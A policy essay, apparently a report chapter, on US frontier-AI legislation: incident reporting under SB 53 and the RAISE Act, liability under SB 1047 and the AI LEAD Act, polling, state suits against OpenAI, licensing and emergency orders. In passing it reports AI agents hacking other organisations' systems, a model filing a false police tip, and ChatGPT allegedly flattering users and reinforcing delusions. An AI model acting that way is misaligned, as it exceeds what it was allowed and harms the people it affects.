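The original RAISE Act comes closest to covering the false tip. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the Act's reportable incidents. But Anthropic had asked for example tasks, so it is debatable whether the model went beyond the request. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the event also had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A single false tip is weak evidence of that. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not have reached the computing threshold in the state laws.

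If the tip had counted, Anthropic would have met California's deadline with six days to spare and missed New York's by six days. Neither deadline would have shortened most of the delay, because both start only once the developer knows, and 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor what their models do.

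A report might not have reached Philadelphia either. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but doesn't mention city police in other states. New York's office will be able to share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include them.

### Why disclosure might avoid absorption

Reporting has advantages over the other measures. It doesn't ban or delay anything, and it requires little from a company beyond the time to write a few paragraphs. AI enthusiasts can support it as readily as sceptics can, because reports help developers avoid each other's mistakes.

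People already know incident reporting from other industries. U.S. airlines must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, and the investigators publish their findings. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. By 2018 every state had such a law, whichever party governed it, which shows that a duty to disclose can spread without becoming a partisan issue.

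But both of these examples are more open than the AI laws. Data-breach laws require companies to notify the people whose data was stolen, and anyone can read an accident investigation. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies send confidential reports to a state office. Companies may admit more in private, and American aviation also has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but confidentiality means that voters rarely see any results from the law. The health law gained support once people could recognise what they would lose without it, and few people would object to losing reports they couldn't read.

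Pollsters have asked more about testing, off switches and new agencies than about incident reporting. The closest result is from the University of Maryland survey, where slightly fewer people supported giving the government information about how companies train their programs than supported testing. The comparison is rough because the question was about training rather than accidents, but it gives no sign that people prefer disclosure to testing.

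If a poll asked whether AI companies should report serious incidents, most people would probably say yes while imagining something like the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 doesn't seem to cover. A better survey would ask one random group that question and show another group the legal definition, which requires death, injury or a higher catastrophic risk. If support were lower in the second group, that might be because people found the law too weak, so the survey would also need to ask whether they did.

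### The campaign against Alex Bores

The main evidence that a reporting law can become a political target is the 2026 congressional campaign of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. He ran in New York's 12th district and lost the Democratic primary. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), two networks of political action committees with money from the AI industry spent $21.3 million for and against him, about two fifths of their total spending on primaries.

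Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, got much of its money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. Anthropic's chief executive donated to Public First, which wants stricter rules and supported Bores. The total includes spending by people who liked what Bores had done, so it doesn't measure the opposition a legislator faces for writing a reporting law.

The content of the advertisements matters more than the total spent on them. Some of the best-known ones against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities. This was shrewd in a Democratic primary, because many voters were angry about immigration raids. But a group can use immigration to punish a legislator for an AI law without persuading anyone that the law is bad. If Leading the Future had thought that voters disliked incident reporting, it could have attacked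 the reporting requirement directly.

The bill that made Bores a target also required much more than reporting. Its original version could have kept a model off the market, which gave AI companies a far stronger reason to fight it than reporting alone would have. And a Democratic primary can't show whether Republicans and Democrats disagree about reporting, because in New York only registered Democrats can vote in one.

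So the Bores campaign is weak evidence that voters judged the measure by their general view of AI. It is better evidence about politicians, because a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even a popular one, and a measure without sponsors won't advance. The effect may not last, because Sledge reports that the industry's committees then became much more cautious and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

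### Little opposition and little effect

Incident reporting may have met little resistance because the laws require little. Newsom and Hochul each signed a reporting law after stopping or weakening a stronger bill. AllSides' opinion article *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025) attributes their treatment of the stronger bills to pressure from technology donors. California's law didn't cover the most serious AI incident of its first year, which suggests that low opposition is a poor measure of success.

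Companies have voluntarily disclosed more than SB 53 required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all described cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. Mission Local notes that journalists, not OpenAI, revealed a hijacking of a German website in May that they linked to the company's agents. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face hack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked. A company that discloses voluntarily also attracts more criticism than one that keeps quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out, whereas a legal duty would apply to both.

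Arnold and Llerena recommend lowering the reporting threshold and requiring more detailed reports. Companies would report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody had been hurt, along with unexpected behaviour that shows new abilities in hacking or biology. Regulators could decide what a report must contain, and investigate if it left important questions unanswered. To limit the burden on companies, most reports could wait until the company had contained the problem, and the state could protect trade secrets. These changes would make the reporting duty more useful without giving the state power to stop anything, but they would also give it many more reports to read. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among California's early decisions, and also want the state to receive more information about serious incidents.

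The industry's resistance to a stronger duty may be weakening. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but not the false tip in Philadelphia, because the model used a public form without bypassing any security. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request but found OpenAI's account of its earlier support for the law "a little funny".

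OpenAI's support is a hard cue to interpret, as company endorsements often are. The hack had embarrassed the company, and a legal duty would put its competitors under the same scrutiny. The Next Web also quotes a more cynical view, that warnings about dangerous unreleased models advertise the models' capabilities.

New York could strengthen its reporting duty with the least political risk. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so no legislator would have to sponsor a bill or defend it in a primary. The office could ask companies how an incident happened, how long it went unnoticed and whom they have told. It can't publish the reports, because *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) exempts them from disclosure. But its yearly report can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, within limits that protect such things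 as trade secrets and public safety. New York therefore has more freedom than California to show voters what it has learned through the law.

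## Liability: California's SB 1047 and the bills after it

Under a reporting law, the authorities may learn that an AI model has harmed someone, but the victim still bears the loss unless a court holds somebody else liable. Most American liability law comes from past court decisions, and people can already sue an AI company whose carelessness harms them. Since 2024, legislators have proposed making these lawsuits easier to win or letting the government sue as well.

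### One accident under three rules

Suppose Rosa runs a bakery. A marketing firm uses an AI agent to collect email addresses, and the agent breaks into her computer and wipes her orders and accounts. She loses $80,000. She has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

Under negligence, Rosa must prove that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in 1947. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

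B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one customer in 20,000 will have an agent that destroys $80,000 worth of someone's records. P × L is then $4 per customer. If a safeguard costing $1 per customer would have prevented this, the developer was careless to leave it out and has to pay Rosa. If the only safeguard cost $6, leaving it out was reasonable, and Rosa bears the loss unless the marketing firm was careless.

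Under strict liability, Rosa only has to prove that the agent caused her loss. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The developer would have to pay her regardless of which safeguard was available. It would still install the $1 safeguard and leave out the $6 one, because $4 in damages costs less than $6 in precautions. Both rules can therefore lead to the same precautions, but strict liability moves the remaining losses from victims to the developer. Rosa also doesn't have to find out what the developer's engineers knew and which tests they skipped.

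Product liability depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, so a developer whose staff worked carefully can still lose a case. To show that a design was defective, Rosa would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her loss.

| Rule | What Rosa must prove | Who bears the loss if a $1 safeguard existed | Who bears it if the only safeguard cost $6 |
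|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused her loss | The developer | Rosa |
| Product liability for a defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented her loss | The developer | Probably Rosa |
| Strict liability | The agent caused her loss | The developer | The developer |

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have let California sue developers who failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes. According to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. The catastrophes, or "critical harms", included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers had four main duties:

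1. Before training a model, they had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol.
2. Before releasing it, they had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
3. Every year, they had to hire an outside auditor and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance.
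4. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 1047's safety duties. Victims gained no new right to sue but kept whatever claims they had under existing law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that developers already owed reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for frontier models.

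Legislators changed the text considerably over the summer. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyses the June version, which differs from the final bill in these ways:

| Subject | June version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety protocols | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
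| Outside audits | A certificate before release, from 2028 | A yearly audit from 2026, with no certificate needed for release |
| When the state could seek fines | After any violation | After a violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30 percent | 10 percent of the computing cost, then 30 percent |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a board | A board only |

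Brookings calls the change to the attorney general's powers the most significant amendment and reports that Anthropic had asked for it. According to Brookings, the state could no longer sue until critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the final text applies this kind of condition to fines and seems to let the attorney general seek a court order earlier. An early order might have mattered more than a fine, since it could have stopped a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

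### How a bill with many parts became a vote on AI

SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers and required companies that rent out computing power to check their largest customers. Few people could have weighed all the bill's provisions, and the public argument centred on a few simple claims about how it would affect AI in California.

One claim concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings found that the bill was ambiguous on this point when Li wrote. A June amendment had limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but another clause still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed the clause in August.

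The worry about open-source AI still had some basis. Brookings notes that people can remove the safeguards from a leading open-source model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless. If large companies had responded by keeping their models closed, they would have hurt start-ups that build on those models, even though the bill imposed no duties on start-ups.

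Claims that the bill directly regulated start-ups were false for almost all of them, because few would have met its $100 million threshold. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The bill then required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but an honest mistake is not perjury, which requires knowingly lying. Legislators later replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

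Voters could not easily use party to judge the bill, because Democrats disagreed about it. Its author, Scott Wiener, was a Democrat, but The American Prospect reports that eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, announced her opposition the next day. The industry was also divided, with OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposing the bill, Elon Musk endorsing it, and Anthropic writing that the amended version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

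An early version of SB 1047 passed the state senate 32 to 1. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the assembly and 30 to 9 in the senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the senate grew even though the amendments had mostly weakened the bill. This suggests that some later opponents were responding to the campaign against it, or to the companies and Democrats who had joined that campaign.

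### Opposite polls in the same summer

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that Californians supported the bill by 59 percent to 20. In August, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, found that they opposed it by 46 percent to 28.

In September, the institute ran another poll, this time working out the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent support and 25 percent opposition. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so chance can't explain the gap between the Chamber's result and the other two. The wording probably can:

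| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | "conduct safety tests and create liability" | "a new California state regulatory agency" | "safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" |
| Who would feel it | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| Case for the bill | Risk of "cyber attacks" and "biological weapons" | None | Risk of "cyberattacks" and "biological weapons" |
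| Case against | "needlessly create red tape" | "taking investment and jobs away from California" | "harming open-source AI" |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

In its question, the Chamber said that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for ignoring "state bureaucrats". Under the final bill, a company that had spent $100 million on computing power for one model would have faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Fines of that size were possible, but few people would call such a company a small start-up. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

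In the preceding question, respondents had also read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They had therefore seen arguments for AI and against regulating it, but none for the bill, before they reached the question on SB 1047.

The jointly worded poll came close to the institute's own July result, which suggests that the July wording hadn't created the majority. But opinion may not have been firm. In July, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure. An advertising campaign could also have used the Chamber's description, and many voters might have heard nothing else.

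The July survey asked about the bill's parts separately too, with these percentages in favour:

| What the question described | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bill, with arguments on both sides | 59 | 71 | 51 | 44 |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73 | 79 | 67 | 70 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70 | 80 | 60 | 63 |
| Testing for catastrophic capabilities | 67 | 75 | 59 | 59 |
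| A new state division to check compliance | 53 | 68 | 43 | 36 |

Republicans were much more willing to make developers liable than to support the whole bill. The comparison favors the individual provisions, because respondents read objections to the bill but not to its provisions. But respondents read no objections to the new state division either, and only 36 percent of Republicans supported it. Like the Republican state legislators who disliked expanding government capacity, Republican respondents seem to have cared about who would enforce a rule as well as its purpose.

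Even the liability question described something different from the bill. It asked about holding developers liable for catastrophic harms "caused by their models", which sounds like strict liability. SB 1047 would have penalised developers only for breaking the bill's rules, most of which required reasonable care. Some people who liked the idea in the question might have found the bill too weak.

The September poll also asked a question that named the bill's supporters, including Musk, and its critics, including Pelosi. Forty-eight percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. Democrats and Republicans were 3 points apart, compared with 15 when the question named nobody. The questions differed in other ways, but one would expect a narrower gap when prominent figures cross the usual party lines.

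### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

These are objections to content, but the first would justify regulating more models and the second would justify regulating fewer uses. Newsom also praised California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". He didn't mention lawsuits, so the veto is poor evidence that liability caused the bill to fail.

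Newsom's choice carried little obvious electoral risk. In the July survey, 47 percent of Californians said that a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't prescribe any particular safety standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would treat all AI systems, however small, as products and let people sue over the harm those systems cause, without depending on an attorney general to sue for them.

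Rosa could sue the developer in federal court although she had never dealt with it. She could argue that it had designed the agent carelessly, had failed to give adequate warnings, had broken an explicit promise about the agent, or had sold it in a dangerously defective condition. On the last claim, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviour as part of a product's design, so the developer couldn't avoid liability by saying it never meant the agent to hack anything.

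Rosa would still have to show that the agent was defective, so this isn't strict liability for everything an AI system does. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design only in its test for careless design, and it gives no separate test for a "defective condition". Courts would have to decide how much the two claims differed.

The marketing firm that used the agent would not normally be liable unless it had misused or substantially changed the agent. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the firm could have to pay Rosa instead. Opponents could fairly tell small businesses that they might have to pay for a technology company's mistakes.

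The sponsors avoided technical terms when explaining the bill to the public. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI product. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. The toy car comparison, unlike an audit or a computing threshold, makes sense to someone who knows nothing about AI.

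A year later, Congress had still not settled the matter, and hacking by AI agents had given lawmakers a new reason to consider liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he worked with the Democrat Chris Murphy on the resulting bill, which includes criminal penalties. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. A law professor at Hawley's hearing urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

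Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Even the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which Eastland expects to lead to fights over who pays (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

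### Eight states against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 without waiting for Congress to act. They alleged that ChatGPT had violated state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Under such laws, a state can usually sue over unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a product injured a particular person.

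The eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then reinforcing their delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping them plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it protects young users better than many competitors do and that it wants rules for the whole industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June.

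The suits are less independent of one another than their number suggests. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same lawyers. The group is also much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Still, seven Republican officials sued a leading AI company while most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were stressing competition with China.

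Most of the alleged harms are everyday ones that no frontier safety law covers. But the states also make claims about hacking, as reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If courts accept those claims, consumer protection law could end up covering some of the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to address.

### What voters want companies to pay for

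In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. It combined a national sample with larger samples from Michigan and five Republican states. About 80 percent of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, as Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report. The survey also asked in which of five cases companies should face "major financial fines or penalties":

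| What the AI did | Support for penalties (%) |
|---|---|
| Persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70 |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70 |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69 |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58 |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43 |

The 27-point range shows that many people considered what the AI had done, because answers based only on general feelings about AI would have been much the same every time. People were about as willing to penalise a company for a rogue model or a terrorist's misuse as for a teenager's suicide. Voters will therefore agree to penalising a company for a catastrophe, even though warnings of one may do little to mobilise them.

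The questions didn't specify whether the company had been careful, which is the main difference between negligence and strict liability. Fines also differ from damages because they go to the government rather than the victim. The institute has campaigned against preemption, and respondents heard no arguments against penalties.

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent heard that a Democratic or Republican candidate took one of three positions on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The party and position were chosen at random. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what will change their vote, but nothing suggests that these voters saw liability as a Democratic idea.

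### The party quarrel over lawsuits

Most people learn in childhood that you pay for the harm you cause. This rule makes AI liability close to an easy issue, whether someone is for or against AI. It also suits people on the left and the right who dislike large companies. In the same survey, 44 percent agreed with a statement by Hawley, shown without his name, that AI serves "a rich and powerful elite".

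But opponents of AI liability already have a hostile label they can use. For decades, business groups and Republicans have campaigned against what they see as greedy trial lawyers and excessive lawsuits, while trial lawyers have mostly supported Democrats. Both sides have already taken positions on AI bills. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the AI LEAD Act. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against excessive litigation, among the opponents of SB 1047.

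The quarrel hasn't yet spread to AI the way the dispute over Obama spread to the Common Core. Republicans have sponsored liability bills and filed lawsuits. In an earlier poll by the Institute for Family Studies, supporters of a family's right to sue an AI company that harms its child outnumbered opponents nine to one. But a child is an especially sympathetic victim. A harder test would describe the same law to one group as making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and to another as helping trial lawyers sue AI companies. If Republican support collapsed in the second group, the toy car comparison wouldn't sustain support for the law for long.

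Sponsors can reduce the danger by letting only attorneys general sue, as SB 1047 did. This gives trial lawyers less to gain, but it also leaves victims dependent on an elected official. Fixed compensation for common injuries would leave less to argue over in court.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability's deeper weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. Spending $100 million a year to remove the risk would benefit society but leave the developer worse off. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it changes what victims have to prove, not how much the company can pay. Liability payments also can't undo any deaths the disaster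 causes.

The usual reply is that liability also helps prevent harm, because companies take precautions to avoid paying. This argument is good in Rosa's $80,000 case but weak for the $500 billion disaster.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. If the developer had to insure itself for $200 billion, a fair premium would be at least $200 million a year. If the insurer dropped that premium once the $100 million precaution had removed the risk, the precaution would be worth buying. Most voters already know the idea from car insurance, which is compulsory because many drivers couldn't pay for a serious crash.

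AI disasters are much harder to insure than car crashes. Insurers set car premiums from millions of past accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, and a $200 billion loss is more than any single insurer could cover. For nuclear accidents, American law requires plant owners to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if damages exceed their coverage. It also caps what they owe, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of the cost of a very large accident. A similar cap for AI would be hard to defend to voters who had supported AI liability because they believed companies should pay for the harm they cause.

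Courts could also award more than the actual damage after a small accident that might easily have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for some of the risk while they could still afford to. Juries would have to judge how close the accident came to being a disaster, and a company facing a large award for a minor accident would have a strong public case against it.

Victims also need to know which model harmed them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Without such a rule, Rosa might never learn whose agent had wiped her computer, in which case no form of liability would help her.

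SB 813, a Californian proposal from 2025, would have made companies immune from civil suits over models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The promise of immunity encourages precautions before any harm occurs, but Rosa would bear her own loss if a certified model had caused it. Compulsory insurance also encourages precautions, since insurers could insist on tests before offering cover, and it doesn't make victims bear their own losses. But a company that couldn't get cover couldn't legally release its model, so insurers would have much the same power as a licensing authority.

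## Licensing and the power to block a release

Licensing gives a public authority, rather than an insurer, the power to keep a model off the market. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and two senators from opposite parties all proposed it. The bills before Congress in 2026 contain weaker forms of this power, mostly under other names.

### What a licence adds to a test

Under a licensing law, the developer has to supply the evidence that justifies permission. This burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models, and tests show that 14 are safe enough and one is dangerous but leave five in doubt. If the government has to prove danger before it can stop a release, 19 models are released, compared with only 14 if developers have to prove safety. If one of the five doubtful models is in fact dangerous, the licensing law will have prevented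 a disaster and held back four harmless products. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the disaster would be and how long the other four have to wait.

An authority can also suspend a licence when new evidence appears. This works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but badly once the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them still has a copy. For open models, the authority therefore has to rely almost entirely on its decision before release.

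### Licensing a company, a training run or a release

People who support "licensing" may have different rules in mind, because a law can require permission at several points:

| What needs a licence | What the authority can judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, staff and safety procedures | The dangers of a particular model |
| A training run | The planned size and the precautions against theft or escape | What the model will be able to do, since it doesn't exist yet |
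| A release | Test results for the finished model | Accidents and theft before release |

The Hugging Face hack happened during testing, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. A licence for the company or the training run could have set standards for the test environment.

American drug companies need permission at two points. To test a new drug on people, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. To sell the drug, the company must then show that it is safe and works. The agency can withdraw its approval if later evidence shows otherwise.

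Nuclear plants have traditionally needed a construction permit and a separate operating licence. Companies can now apply for both together, but they still can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that they built the plant as approved. The commission also licenses the people who operate the controls.

Both agencies can measure things that an AI authority couldn't. A drug has a stated use and a known group of patients, so a trial can show whether it does them more good than harm. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before anyone builds it. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its abilities are hard to predict from its training plan. An authority could still refuse a licence to a developer with weak security, but its judgements about the models themselves would be less reliable than the comparison with medicines suggests.

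### From Altman's proposal to the Risk Evaluation Act

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023 before a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework, which was an outline rather than a bill. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep their licences, companies would have to test models before release and report incidents. The framework also called for companies to be liable for harm, so it combined all four measures.

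CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far the politics have shifted since 2023, when OpenAI advocated licensing. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Milder forms of the idea survived in Congress. A 2024 bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power.

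Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

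The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. In effect, the bill creates a licence to release whose only condition is cooperation with the testing. That condition may be stricter than it looks, because a developer is out of compliance until it has supplied everything the department needs, and officials could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more.

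A stricter system could follow. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, which could include nationalization. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. But the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department couldn't change which models it covers without a vote in Congress.

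### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors but not developers. A developer doesn't need permission to train or release a model. The government can stop it afterwards, through a procedure set out in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting it. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
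2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the secretary has to make a written finding and issue a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time.
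5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. An auditor who concluded that a model from one of the largest developers posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

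This reverses the burden of proof in a licensing system. Of the 20 models in the example, the secretary would have good grounds to stop only the one that tests had shown to be dangerous. But the power is broader than a licence to release, because it also covers development and a company's internal use of a model. An order could have halted the test that led to the Hugging Face hack if officials had known about the danger in time. The bill would help them find out about such dangers by requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt, which California's SB 53 doesn't require.

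The bill defines an emergency loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A model that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon might qualify as soon as its developer finished it. If the courts accepted that reading, the commerce secretary would have close to a general power to block releases.

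### The Senate's unpublished draft

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a more direct power to block models. The Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported what aides and a lobbyist said about the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

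Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test their products. This would move some of the burden of proof to the developer. The negotiators had not settled what counts as "reasonable" or what happens when the proof is weak, and the size of the shift depends on both.

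Stan reports that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. She also published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz saying that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

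| Proposal | Does a developer need permission first? | What could stop a model | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Yes | Refusal or loss of a licence | Published as an outline |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Only in the sense that it must join the testing programme | Failure to take part | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No | An emergency order | Sent to two House committees on 23 July 2026 |
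| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided | A government decision that the model is unsafe | Talks stalled in late September |

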